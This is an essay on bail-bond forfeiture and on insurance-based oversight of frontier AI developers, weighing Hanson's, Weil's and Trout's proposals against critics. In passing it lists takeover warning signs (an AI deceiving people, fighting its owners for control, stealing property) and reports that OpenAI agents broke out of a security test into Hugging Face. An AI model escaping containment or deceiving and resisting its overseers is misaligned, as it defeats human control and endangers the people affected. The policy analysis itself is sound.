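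In 2026 Florida's legislature considered a bill, HB 1017, that would have extended the refund scale to three years. On a $10,000 bond, the refund for a defendant caught after 700 days would have risen from $5,000 to $6,500, and for one caught after 1,000 days from nothing to $4,500. Bondsmen would have had a reason to pursue fugitives for longer, but losing a client would also have cost them less. The bill would also have required courts to return cash posted by a charitable bail fund to the defendant instead of the fund, leaving the fund less to spend on the next person.

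Two House committees approved the bill with no votes against, but it died on the House calendar on 13 March 2026, according to the Florida Senate's bill history, *CS/CS/HB 1017* (2026). The Florida Senate had passed a similar bill by 36 votes to 1 in February, but it died in the House on the same day.

### What courts collect

Even an undisputed forfeiture needs several officials to act on it. A judge has to start the process, a clerk has to notify the sureties, a prosecutor has to pursue those who default, and a regulator has to suspend those who still refuse to pay. All of them have more urgent work. In Pennington County, South Dakota, journalists found 104 cases between 2016 and 2018 in which a judge had revoked a bond because the defendant missed court, but the court had not begun forfeiture proceedings in any of them.

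New Jersey's Commission of Investigation reviewed all 21 counties and found that they rarely collected the full bail. In 2013 officials settled 1,836 forfeitures for an average of 12.5% of the bond. At that rate, a bondsman who loses a client on a $10,000 bond owes $1,250, which is $250 more than the $1,000 premium. In the invented monitoring example above, cutting the bondsman's exposure from $10,000 to $1,250 would reduce the monitoring worth paying for from $300 to about $92. An audit in Douglas County, Georgia, found a practice of asking for only 5% of the bond.

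Some of the strongest criticism has come from the courts. A committee of the Utah State Courts reported in 2015 that the "supposedly powerful incentive" commercial bonds create to ensure defendants appear "does not exist". It thought the bonds would be worthless unless the state simplified and improved its forfeiture process, a criticism of how the state collects as much as of the bondsmen. In a 2017 case about a defendant's misconduct on release, a New Hampshire judge described a surety that seemed "content to post the bonds and then forget the whole thing".

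Bail bonds in Texas have critics on the political right as well as the left. Right On Crime's *Accountability, Transparency, and Public Safety* (2026) calls for the state to regulate bondsmen in place of the counties, but not for abolition. It quotes Troy McKinney, chairman of the bail board in Harris County, which includes Houston, who told the *Houston Chronicle* in 2025 that forfeitures happened "less than 1%, maybe 1%, of the time". This was an impression, not a count, and it is unclear whether he meant 1% of all bonds or 1% of missed dates. A rate of 1% of all bonds would be merely low, since three or four in every hundred clients may stay missing, but 1% of missed dates would mean that the county hardly ever enforces a bond. Older newspaper investigations found $26 million in unpaid forfeitures in Harris County and about $35 million in Dallas County, some of it decades old.

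The usual penalty for not paying is suspension, which at least 23 states allow. This would be severe, because a bondsman who cannot write bonds has no income. But Dallas County's board had not revoked anyone's licence for non-payment in the years before journalists looked into it. In Pinellas County, Florida, auditors found that three insurers had written more than 7,000 new bonds, worth $24 million, while they owed money that should have barred them from writing any. Mississippi's trade association for bondsmen admits that agents facing suspension sometimes just change the agency's name.

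### How much the industry's explanation covers

Bail companies say they pay little because they end up owing little. Lexington National, a major bail insurer, called even its small reported losses "mostly a timing issue", since it usually recovers the money later. If a client misses court on Monday and the bondsman brings them in on Friday, it makes sense for the court to cancel the forfeiture, because the bondsman has done what the court wanted.

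Helland and Tabarrok's figures offer considerable support for this, since only three or four clients in a hundred are still at large after a year. If bondsmen paid only for those, the bill in the opening example would fall from $180,000 to between $30,000 and $40,000. Returning defendants may therefore explain about four-fifths of the puzzle, but the remainder is still more than 30% of premiums.

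Collateral may help bondsmen cover large forfeitures, but courts would still receive the money, and in San Francisco they received little. Commercial agents posted almost all of the $317 million in bonds written there in 2015 and 2016, and the authorities collected $128,727 in forfeitures from them. That is about 0.4% of the premiums, if agents charged the usual 10%. If three or four defendants in every hundred had stayed missing, and their bonds had been of average size, the bondsmen would have owed roughly $10 million. This estimate is rough, because it applies felony data from the 1990s to a different city and people with large bonds may flee less often, but it would have to be about eighty times too high to explain the gap.

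A California Department of Insurance investigation found that one surety had about 1,500 forfeitures in each of 2012 and 2013, and that courts collected on only 32. In many of the other cases, the defendant may have returned in time, but we can't tell how many from these figures alone.

Maryland's records look much better for the industry, but they don't show how often bondsmen recovered defendants and how often judges simply excused the forfeitures. Out of more than $36 million in forfeitures in 2010, bondsmen left only about $300,000 unpaid and paid another $1.7 million late. The state classed the other $34 million as "satisfied", a category that included forfeitures bondsmen had paid as well as those courts had excused or struck out.

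To tell the explanations apart, someone would need to follow individual bonds from the missed court date to the final payment and match the court's records with the bondsman's.

| What happened | Court's record | Bondsman's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant returned in time | Forfeiture cancelled, with an early return date | No payment |
| The family bore the loss | Forfeiture paid | Payment, then recovery from collateral or co-signers |
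| The bondsman bore the loss | Forfeiture paid | Payment, with nothing recovered |
| The court excused or failed to collect the debt | Defendant still missing; forfeiture cancelled, reduced or unpaid | Little or no payment |

The record would also have to show who brought the defendant back, because otherwise a bondsman who makes an arrest looks the same as one who waits for the sheriff. Texas is far from having such data. Right On Crime notes that the state attorney general's totals do not separate bail forfeitures from property that police seize, and that nobody reports how often each company's clients miss court. Florida is slightly closer. From July 2026, out-of-state bail insurers must report their premiums there, as local insurers already did (Bongat 2026, *Florida pulls out-of-state bail bond insurers into premium reporting regime*). But premiums don't show how much the bail industry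 owes when defendants disappear.

### Courts and legislators with a stake in bail

Forfeiture laws are weak partly because the bail industry has helped write them. In the 1990s the industry set up the American Bail Coalition, which includes about half of the surety companies. The coalition worked with the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that charges companies for access to state legislators. Gordon credits the two groups with helping to write and pass twelve state bills. The industry also gave almost $700,000 to local political campaigns in California between 2002 and 2011. Surety companies later spent at least $4 million there to defeat Proposition 25, a 2020 ballot measure to replace cash bail.

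The industry's concentration makes this spending worthwhile. A small bondsman who paid for a lobbying campaign would share the benefit with 25,000 competitors, whereas each of the nine companies behind the insurers can expect to keep much of it. Still, much of the money has gone into defending money bail itself, and it is harder to trace a particular grace period or notice rule to a particular payment. Gordon shows that the industry has the means and motive to influence the rules, and that the rules suit it. The failure of Florida's bill suggests that the industry does not get every change that would help it.

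In some places bondsmen also help run the bodies that supervise them. Alabama set up a board in 2019 to license and regulate the trade. Seven of its nine members are professional bond agents, and the state bondsmen's association nominates the other two, a judge and a court clerk. The conflict of interest is milder in Texas, where each county board reserves one seat for a bondsman alongside judges, the sheriff and other officials. North Carolina requires anyone opening a bail business to spend a year as an apprentice to a licensed bondsman and then get that bondsman's approval. Gordon points out that a charitable bail fund would have little chance of meeting that condition.

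A court can also gain a financial interest in the bail trade without anyone lobbying the judge. In New Orleans, 1.8% of the value of each commercial bond went into the criminal court's Judicial Expense Fund, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center. The fund helped pay for the judges' secretaries, law clerks and court reporters, though not for the judges' own salaries. Bond fees supplied 20% to 25% of the fund's spending. Harry Cantrell, the magistrate who set bail, was one of the 13 judges who administered the fund.

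Cantrell required a secured money bond from about half of the people arrested. One of them, Adrian Caliste, spent more than two weeks in jail on a misdemeanour arrest before he could buy a $5,000 bond. The fund received 1.8% of the bond's value, or $90. It would have received nothing if Cantrell had released Caliste on a promise to return.

Caliste sued, and in *Caliste v. Cantrell* (2019) the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that letting a magistrate both raise this money and help decide how to spend it violated due process. The court reasoned that the need for income might make Cantrell "partisan to maintain the high level of contribution", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Caliste v. Cantrell*. It did not need to find that Cantrell had ever set bail for the money, only that the temptation was strong enough.

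Martin argues in *When Bail Is Due, So Is Process* that the same unconstitutional structure was the law throughout Louisiana. A separate state fee of 2% on bail premiums went to the courts, sheriffs, district attorneys and public defenders. Gordon quotes a New Orleans prosecutor who said the fee gave everyone in criminal justice a financial interest in commercial bonds. WWNO, a local radio station, reported that the federal judges had suggested cutting the tie between the amount of bail and the court's fund. Louisiana later passed a law to deal with the New Orleans judges' conflict of interest.

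A court that earns a fee on every commercial bond has a reason to collect forfeitures leniently, because strict collection could put some bondsmen out of business. *Caliste* was about setting bail, so the judges did not need to decide whether New Orleans had been lenient for that reason. The designer of a guarantee could avoid this conflict of interest by ensuring that the body that collects from guarantors does not depend on fees from their sales.

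### The English ban on repaying a surety

English law tries to preserve the surety's motive by making it a crime, under section 9 of the Bail Act 1976, to agree to cover what someone may lose by standing surety for a defendant. Both parties are guilty, whether they agree before or after the surety signs, whether or not the person ever becomes a surety, and whether the repayment would be in cash or something else of value. The maximum sentence is 12 months in prison, and prosecution requires the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions.

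American bondsmen would routinely commit this offence under section 9. For example, a mother who co-signs her son's bond promises to repay the bondsman if her son disappears, and both she and the bondsman would be guilty.

The reasoning is much older than the Act. In *Herman v Jeuchner* (1885), a court had ordered a man to find a surety for his good behaviour. He deposited the full sum with the surety and later sued to get it back, but lost. One judge, Brett, said that a surety who already holds the money "has no interest in taking care" that the other person obeys the court. *United States v. Simmons* (1891) quotes this passage in rejecting two men who offered to be sureties on a $50,000 bond. The defendant, already convicted of helping a bank president embezzle, had joined four other people in promising to cover any loss the two men suffered. The court said that it was relying on the sureties'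 vigilance, and that bail was not meant to let a prisoner pay to escape punishment.

English courts later treated such agreements as criminal. In *R v Porter* (1910) they treated one as a conspiracy to effect a public mischief, a vague offence. The House of Lords ruled in 1974 that this had never been a separate crime. The Law Commission's *Codification of the Criminal Law* (1975), a paper on reforming conspiracy law, records that Viscount Dilhorne, one of the 1974 judges, thought *Porter* and several similar cases might instead fit established offences such as perverting the course of justice. The 1976 Act removed any doubt by making indemnity a separate offence.

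American courts took the opposite view. Williston, in *Contracts To Indemnify Sureties On Bail Bonds*, gives a better reason for this than Holmes's remark in *Leary* that it did not matter who bore the loss. Williston says the English argument has little force where the law lets defendants post their own cash. A court that accepts $10,000 from a defendant without a surety has decided that money is enough, so it has little reason to object to a surety who holds the same $10,000 as security.

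That answers the objection only if the surety's job is to supply money and not to watch the defendant. A surety bond for an AI developer would face the same objection if it carried the usual right of recourse. A ban on recourse keeps sureties watchful, but it also leaves some defendants without a surety, because few people would risk $10,000 for a stranger with no hope of repayment, whatever the fee.

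## The case for insurers as guarantors

Insurers risk their own money for strangers, usually with no right to recover it from the client. They can afford to because they spread the losses over many premiums. Since an insurer pays for losses, it has a reason to find out how likely they are. It therefore seems a better guarantor than a bondsman who holds a lien on somebody's house. The economist Robin Hanson has applied this reasoning first to ordinary crime and then to AI.

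### Hanson's vouchers

Hanson's *Who Vouches For You?* proposes that everyone should have an insurer, or "voucher", who is liable for any crime they commit. Courts would punish nearly all crimes with fines. If the client could not pay, the voucher would, and would then punish the client as their contract allowed. A client who wanted a lower premium might accept a curfew or an ankle bracelet, let the voucher read their email, or agree to share the punishment if a friend committed a crime. The state would still decide what counts as a crime and who is guilty.

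A longer version, *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, proposes requiring everyone to carry at least a few million dollars of insurance. Firms selling it would mainly have to show that they could pay. Being uninsured might be the only crime that needs an official punishment other than a fine.

Private bounty hunters would gather evidence, take cases to court and earn a bounty for each conviction, so vouchers would not have to detect crimes themselves. In *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, Hanson sets the fine at the harm a crime does divided by the chance of catching the offender, plus enforcement costs. Leaving those costs aside, a crime that does $10,000 of harm and leads to a conviction one time in four would carry a fine of $40,000. The voucher and client would then expect to lose $10,000 between them each time the client offended, so they would have a reason to spend up to that much to prevent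 each offence.

A reader's comment under *Who Vouches For You?* points out that vouchers "have every reason to help you get away with a crime," because they lose money when a court convicts the client, not when the client offends. A voucher might prefer not to read a client's email if a bounty hunter could later demand the messages. Bounty hunters are a partial answer, but *Violent Offense Under Bounties & Vouchers* concedes that in English history some faked evidence and others took money from guilty people to lose cases on purpose. Hanson adds that the police have done these things too. An AI insurer would be in the voucher's position, because it pays when a court holds the developer liable, not whenever a model does harm.

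*Foom Liability* carries the idea over to AI. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that its owners lose control of it, and it then kills everyone. Nobody could collect damages after that. Hanson worries about this less than some people do, but argues that for every such disaster there would probably be many near misses, and that developers who had to pay heavily for near misses would also take more care to avoid the disaster. They would be strictly liable, meaning liable however careful they had been, as the law already treats people who use dynamite or keep tigers. The damages, *D*, would be

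*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*.

Here *H* is the harm to the victims, *M* is a fixed extra sum and *F* is a multiplier greater than one. *N* is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm: the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had negligent owners, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, or stole property. Suppose *M* is $1 million, *F* is 2, and an AI agent does $9 million of damage. The owner owes $10 million if none of the signs contributed, $80 million if three did, and $2.56 billion if all eight did.

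Hanson would require developers to insure against liabilities they could not pay themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people who take the scenario seriously, replied that he could see the plan "actually helping" if it applied worldwide.

The Institute for Law & AI argues that no court could enforce an award for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or brings down the legal system. It therefore wants courts to impose punitive damages earlier, when a smaller accident could easily have been much worse. The institute's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) combines this with strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses. If the insurance also covered the punitive damages, however, they would affect the developer only through its premium, so their deterrent effect would depend on how well the insurer priced the risk.

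### Insurers in place of regulators

Hanson's vouchers are hypothetical, but the law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurers already do much of a safety regulator's work in several industries, and could sometimes do it better. Regulators need information to set standards, decide who may carry on an activity and check the results. In a shorter version published by the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue say that government regulators have no general advantage in getting that information and do not earn more for performing well. An insurer sees the claims of thousands of clients, and loses money if it misreads them.

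Ben-Shahar and Logue give housing as one example. They note that the federal government leaves building standards largely to states and local authorities. Most buyers cannot tell how a house would stand up to high winds, fire or an earthquake. Property insurers have responded by rating local building codes and pressing for stricter ones.

Insurers have a financial reason to reduce their customers' risks, even though those risks create demand for insurance. Once an insurer has sold a policy at a fixed premium, it keeps the money it would have paid on any claim it prevents. Fewer claims also let it win customers by charging less, and many large companies buy insurance partly for the safety advice that comes with it.

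### Weil's plan for compulsory cover

The law professor Gabriel Weil applies this argument to frontier AI in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). He proposes that the government require developers to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance and check that the insurers can pay. Insurers, rather than officials, would have to judge whether a model is safe when setting prices.

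Insurers have few past AI disasters on which to base premiums, so they would use what they can observe beforehand, such as the computing power used in training, the model's results on capability and safety tests, and how widely the developer deploys it. They would charge more where the evidence was unclear, so a developer could lower its premium by giving evaluators more access.

The policy would also contain safety rules. If an insurer found that a developer kept a powerful model on poorly guarded servers, it could make cover conditional on better security. It would also have a reason to keep checking, because its money stays at risk until the policy ends.

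Policies would last a year and cover the whole company, so the insurer would not have to write a new one for every model update. After a major change, the insurer would underwrite the company again, deciding whether to cover it and at what price. Weil's examples are a new frontier training run, a decision to let anyone download a model, and model abilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated.

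Insurers could hire the AI specialists they need, or pay an independent firm to do the evaluation. Either way, the evaluators would answer to a company that loses money if they are wrong. Under the main rival plan, developers would choose and pay government-licensed verifiers. Weil thinks a verifier hoping for repeat business would grade leniently, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. The government could withdraw the licences of lenient verifiers, but it would need expertise to identify them, and the plan uses verifiers because the government lacks that expertise.

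Suppose a developer has a 4% chance each year of causing a $500 million loss, and an evaluator puts the chance at 1%. A certifier that accepts the lower figure still collects its fee, but an insurer that accepts it and charges $6 million a year for full cover loses an average of $14 million a year. This exposure to losses is a real advantage of using insurers as guarantors, but the losses can take years to appear. The insurer has about an 82% chance of having no claims in its first five years, during which the policy would look profitable.

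Weil also wants compulsory insurance because a developer may be unable to pay the damages it owes. A company with $10 billion in assets loses no more from a $100 billion judgment than from a $10 billion one. It has little reason to insure against the difference, because that insurance would mostly protect its victims, so the law would have to require it. If the premium made some practice unaffordable, Weil would regard that as the intended result.

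Weil argues that insurers can price such a new risk because they covered satellite launches before they had a history of satellite losses. They need a price at which they are willing to sell cover, not a precise probability. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's back policies for chatbot errors. These AI policies cover much smaller risks than the ones the plan is meant for, and the satellite policies mainly covered the owners' own property.

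Some catastrophes would bankrupt the insurer as well as the developer, and Weil accepts that in those cases the insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. The plan would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of dangers that the premium does not reflect. Weil adds that the same precautions often prevent both small and large disasters. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The weak safeguards and failed containment that allowed this breach could also lead to something far worse.

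This is plausible for containment and for security against theft, but less convincing for dangers that produce no small insurance claims before a large one. The evidence from bail is a mild reason for caution, since bondsmen seem to have got more clients to court without reducing the crimes those clients committed.

### Fires, boilers and cars

Weil argues that insurers have done this kind of work before, and three precedents come up repeatedly.

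| Precedent | Who paid for the checks | Who suffered the harm | Frequency of losses | Evidence that insurers caused the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriters Laboratories | Fire insurers at first; manufacturers now | Owners and occupants of buildings; users of products | Common | Historical account only |
| Boiler inspection | Insurers, out of boiler owners' premiums | Owners, workers and bystanders | Common in the age of steam | Historical account only |
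| Highway-safety ratings | Car insurers | Drivers, passengers and pedestrians | Very common | Some statistical evidence, mostly indirect |

Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products and puts its mark on those that pass, began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau. Fire insurers, who had to pay when buildings with the new electric wiring burned down, backed it. They had a motive to find out what was dangerous and spent money on doing so, but Weil gives no figures for how many fires they prevented.

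Manufacturers now pay for the tests, an arrangement Weil opposes for AI. One explanation is that people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, so they look for a trustworthy mark, whereas an AI system might attack a company that never bought it. This distinction is reasonable, but it also means a certifier with no claims to pay can stay reliable for decades if customers care enough.

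Boilers are closer to AI in this respect, because an explosion could kill workers and neighbours who had no say in buying the boiler. Weil credits insurers with building the inspection system. But better steel, engineering codes and state laws could also have made boilers safer. Weil cites no evidence that separates these causes, such as a comparison of insured and uninsured boilers of the same age and design.

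The evidence on cars is better. Much of it appears in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout's long survey of when insurers reduce harm. Trout has a professional interest in the answer, as an employee of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI products. The company did not fund the research.

Insurers with about 80% of the American car market support the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. According to Trout, insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road-safety agency did, and later lobbied to make airbags compulsory. The institute's headlight ratings correlate with crash rates at night, which suggests that the ratings identify better headlights. The correlation doesn't show how many cars got better headlights as a result of insurers funding the ratings.

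Evidence about drivers is more direct, but mixed. Trout cites a study by Jin and Vasserman of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and became 30% safer once the monitoring started. But Trout also cites Cohen and Dehejia (2004), who found strong evidence that having car insurance made people drive less carefully.

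The highway institute also differs from an insurer under Weil's plan because carmakers neither choose the institute nor pay for its ratings. A frontier developer would be both the company the insurer inspects and a customer it hopes to keep.

The best support for compulsory insurance may come from research on pollution. Trout reads this research as showing that insurance reduced accidents such as leaks from storage tanks, and cites Boomhower's (2019) study of drilling as evidence that requiring insurance can improve outcomes. For frequent, minor pollution, insurance seems to have helped only a little, and sometimes to have made companies more careless.

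### When insurance reduces harm

To explain this mixed record, Trout starts with two opposing effects of insurance. Coverage creates moral hazard, but insurers also work to prevent losses. Insurance reduces harm only if this prevention outweighs the moral hazard.

Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 3% to 1%. It prevents $20 million of harm on average, so society would want the developer to buy it. Whether the developer wants to buy it depends on who would pay for the accident.

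| The developer's position | Average saving to the developer | Will it buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, and able to pay $1 billion | $20 million | Yes |
| Uninsured, with only $300 million to lose | $6 million | No |
| Fully insured, at the same premium with or without the safeguard | Nothing | No |
| Fully insured, at a premium that reflects the safeguard | $20 million | Yes |

The developer in the first row already has the right incentive, so insurance cannot improve on that case. Insurance can help in the second row, but only if the insurer notices the safeguard and either adjusts the premium or makes the safeguard a condition of cover. Trout therefore asks what is distorting developers' decisions before asking whether insurers could correct it.

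Being judgment-proof, or unable to pay damages in full, is the textbook distortion and the one Weil stresses. Trout took the same view in earlier work but was surprised to conclude that other distortions probably matter more for frontier AI. Commercial insurers seemed able to provide at most about $20 billion to one company. The largest technology companies could pay that themselves, though several startups could not. Trout also doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

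Competition may distort developers' decisions about safety. A developer already has a reason to stop its chatbot inventing facts, because doing so will win customers, but preventing a rare catastrophe wins few customers and may delay a release. Safety research can also help rivals who did not pay for it. Trout compares the industry to American nuclear power after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, when one operator's failure damaged every operator's reputation. A careless AI developer would bear only part of such damage. Founders may also be overconfident, and the company that moves fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger. Some developers may expect the government to rescue them.

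Trout supports this with reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers said safety research should have a higher priority. This is decent evidence that developers spend too little on preventing catastrophes, but it doesn't show whether an insurer would make them spend more.

One clear advantage of an insurer is that it does not mind which developer wins the race. How hard it works to prevent losses depends on its line of business. Industry insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Harm also has to appear soon enough for insurers to adjust premiums. Asbestos claims arrived decades after the exposure, when some of the companies responsible no longer existed. Insurers that specialise in one industry tend to prevent more losses than general insurers, and mutuals, which their policyholders own,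 have the best record.

Liability law matters because, as Hanson's reader pointed out, an insurer can reduce its claims by helping the developer avoid blame instead of making the model safer. Trout calls this the most severe way for regulation by insurance to fail, and notes that lawyers hired by cyber insurers have buried damaging information. Strict liability makes this tactic less attractive, because a developer cannot escape liability by arguing that it took reasonable care.

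Trout argues that insurers can be especially useful for rare disasters, even though these don't produce the steady supply of claims that insurers learned from with fires and car crashes. When losses are small and frequent, an insurer can sell limited cover and wait for data. When a single loss could reach $2 billion, waiting is too risky, so the insurer has to study how an accident might happen. The pollution research fits this pattern, but it concerns leaking tanks, which are a familiar kind of accident. Trout's review of past catastrophes found that insurers priced risks fairly well when they knew what to look for, and badly when they had not considered the risk at all, as with the attacks of 11 September 2001.

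### A narrow mandate and a single insurer

Trout expects little from a law requiring AI companies in general to insure against many kinds of harm. With policy limits of around $100 million, insurers would compete for customers, exclude catastrophes where the law let them, and wait for claims. The biggest developers would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company.

The alternative would apply to only a few frontier developers and a short list of catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or an attack with biological weapons. Each developer would need at least around $2 billion of cover from an outside insurer with a strong financial rating. The policy could not exclude the listed catastrophes.

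Nobody sells such a policy. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few hundred million dollars of cover might cost 6% to 10% of the limit, and that the market would probably fail for cover much above $500 million. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $120 million to $200 million a year.

The government would therefore have to create the insurer. Trout proposes that it encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to set up a joint underwriting association if they don't. In such an association, insurers share a risk that none of them wants to take alone, and the government can force them to take part. Developers should prefer the mutual, because it would return any surplus to them. They could also lend it engineers, which would help with insurers' shortage of AI expertise.

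Either body would almost certainly have a monopoly, which Trout counts as an advantage. If several insurers compete, one that pays to make a client safer may lose that client to a rival offering a lower price. A single insurer would keep more of the benefit from its research. Weil, by contrast, relies on competition to punish insurers that get the price wrong. That probably works for accidents that happen every year, but it helps little with one that has never happened, because an insurer can undercut its rivals for a long time before anyone learns whether its price was too low.

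A monopoly insurer could also slow safety improvements. Where the law requires only reasonable care, courts often judge a company by what the rest of its industry does. Trout warns that a single insurer might resist a safety improvement at one developer because the higher standard would make its other clients easier to sue. Strict liability would remove that motive too, so the plan depends on a change in liability law as well as mandatory insurance.

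The conflict of interest is harder to remove in a mutual, because the developers it inspects would own it. Trout thinks they would police one another, since a disaster at one would hurt them all, and cites the nuclear operators' mutual, which uses inspection results to set premiums. But nuclear operators also faced a federal regulator that could revoke their licences. Without such a regulator, a handful of developers might vote for lenient inspections and low premiums. Alabama's bail board, which bond agents dominate, is a discouraging precedent. The strong financial rating that Trout would require should discourage premiums too low to cover the risk, but the government could not tell from it whether the mutual's inspectors were able to refuse cover to an owner.

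## The case against insurers and for public supervision

Weil and Trout both expect an insurer with enough money at stake to make a developer safer. Their critics answer that an insurer can protect itself more easily by charging higher premiums, limiting what it will pay, or excluding the risk from the policy, none of which necessarily makes an accident less likely.

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz made the general case in 2022. They coined the term "regulation thesis", which Trout has since adopted, for the idea that insurers make their clients safer, and they think the idea is far too hopeful. Suppose an uninsured company has a 3% chance of a serious accident each year. Once it has insurance, it grows careless and the chance rises to 5%, until the insurer's inspections bring it down to 4%. The public was still safer before the company bought the policy. Abraham and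 Schwarcz think most of what insurers do is limit the extra risk that insurance creates.

To get the risk below 3%, the insurer would need a reason to spend money on safety, enough information to spend it well, and enough market power to make clients comply. Trout credits the critics with finding failures in which insurers lacked one or more of these. Some charged too little to win market share, some could not coordinate, and some encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information that might make them liable.

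### Insurers of company directors

Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance pays when shareholders sue the people who run a company. Bad management leads to lawsuits, so D&O insurers have a reason to monitor it. But Baker and Griffith (2007) found in *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* that these insurers neither monitored companies during the policy nor controlled the cost of defending claims afterwards. Baker and Griffith concluded that this was partly because managers choose the policy, which the company pays for, and have little wish to buy supervision of themselves.

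One interviewee, who had run a D&O insurer that tried and failed to help clients avoid lawsuits, explains why in The D&O Diary's *Why Aren't D & O Insurers Better Corporate Governance Monitors?* (2006). Companies turned down even free help if it took up their time, because some competitor would always sell the same cover without making them "jump through hoops". Many distrusted their insurer, and some of their lawyers warned that the help was a trick to find grounds for refusing a claim. Good advisers were expensive, and competition had pushed premiums too low for the insurer to pay for them or offer a worthwhile discount. The benefits were also less certain than those of a fire sprinkler, because even a well-run company can face a lawsuit when share prices fall across its industry.

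The same writer rejects Baker and Griffith's suggestion that the insurance makes managers reckless, and says managers hardly think about it before they act and worry far more about disgrace, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Justice. This is one insider's impression, but if it is right, public enforcement was already doing the job that economists had expected insurers to do.

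D&O insurers had not changed much by 2020. *A Critique of Requiring Mandatory D&O Insurer Rotation* (The D&O Diary, 2020) discusses work by another law professor, Verstein, who observed that they still did not make preventive measures a condition of cover, unlike insurers in many other lines. More recently, Miazad's *D&O Insurers as Climate Governance Monitors* (2024) argues that some have begun to watch how boards handle climate change, because climate losses threaten the insurance industry's own finances. This fits Trout's view that insurers pay attention when a loss could ruin them.

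### What cyber insurers asked of their clients

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data theft, is a closer precedent for AI. It involves a new technology that changes quickly, and the American government once hoped that insurers would make that technology safer. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes a meeting that the Department of Homeland Security held in October 2012 to help the market grow. The theory was that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked, reward clients who used them, and update their demands every year, while a regulator might take years to write one rule.

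Cyber insurers relied mainly on questionnaires. They asked whether the client encrypted its data, installed software updates promptly, had a plan for responding to an attack and used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A company could truthfully answer yes to every question and still be easy to hack, for instance if it had left multi-factor authentication switched off on some old accounts. Because insurers could not measure security well, most set premiums by the client's revenue and industry, so a company that spent heavily on security might pay the same as a careless competitor.

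*Insuring Cyberinsecurity* (Talesh, 2025) draws on interviews with people across the trade and reports that insurers were reluctant even to check applicants' answers. They tended to do so only after a claim, when a false answer could justify refusing to pay. One security chief thought his company's application had been too generous and changed several answers from yes to no. The insurer asked no questions and renewed the policy at a lower premium. A broker said that whenever a new insurer entered the market, the others would "scratch off another question" to keep their customers.

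Insurers also offered training, security scans and advice, but more than one risk manager told Talesh that fewer than 10% of clients used them. Some clients feared the insurer would use what it learned against them, as D&O clients had. Others thought the services were poor, and a security expert said they had to be, because nobody can provide $120,000 worth of security out of a $20,000 premium.

### How lawyers limited what insurers learned

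Insurers that could not inspect their clients struggled to learn from past attacks. Companies did not have to report most kinds of attack, and many kept quiet to protect their reputations. Attackers also changed their methods as defences improved, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones.

Lawyers made the problem worse. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) drew on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. A company that discovers a breach usually calls a lawyer first, and the lawyer hires the technical investigators. This can make their findings confidential legal material that people suing the company cannot obtain. CrowdStrike, a large security firm, reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

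To keep breach investigations confidential, lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements and, increasingly, not to write a final report. They also routinely refused to give insurers anything in writing. An insurer could therefore pay for a breach without finding out which safeguard had failed.

Insurers had helped to create this system. Legal costs were often the largest direct expense of an early data breach, averaging $1.07 million in a 2015 survey that Schwarcz and Wolff cite, compared with $990,000 for detecting and investigating it. Calling in a lawyer early could save money on the claim at hand, but it later hurt all insurers, because none of them could learn much from the others' losses or even from their own. An insurer of AI developers would have the same incentive to call in lawyers early after an accident, and the evidence it helped to suppress might be what other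 developers needed to prevent a worse one.

### Ransomware and Trout's reply

In 2019 and 2020 insurers faced an unexpected surge of claims from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In a second article, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff say insurers doubled or tripled many clients' premiums. Insurers also limited how much cyber cover they sold, and many excluded some of the most dangerous attacks, such as those by foreign states or on critical infrastructure.

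Trout draws a more favourable conclusion from the same market, using loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. Insurers usually aim for a ratio of 40% to 60%. In 2017 two huge cyberattacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, together caused about $3 billion in insured losses, but the industry's ratio that year was only 32.4%. The ratio jumped in 2020 and 2021 and then returned to normal. Trout blames the jump on the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers, and says hardly anyone foresaw this.

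The pandemic plausibly explains much of the damage, but not the rise in claims that was already under way in 2019. Healthy loss ratios show only that premiums covered claims, which an insurer can achieve by raising prices and excluding the worst cases, without preventing any attacks. Trout acknowledges that exclusions contributed to the profits, and that good pricing for the market as a whole is little evidence that each client paid the right price.

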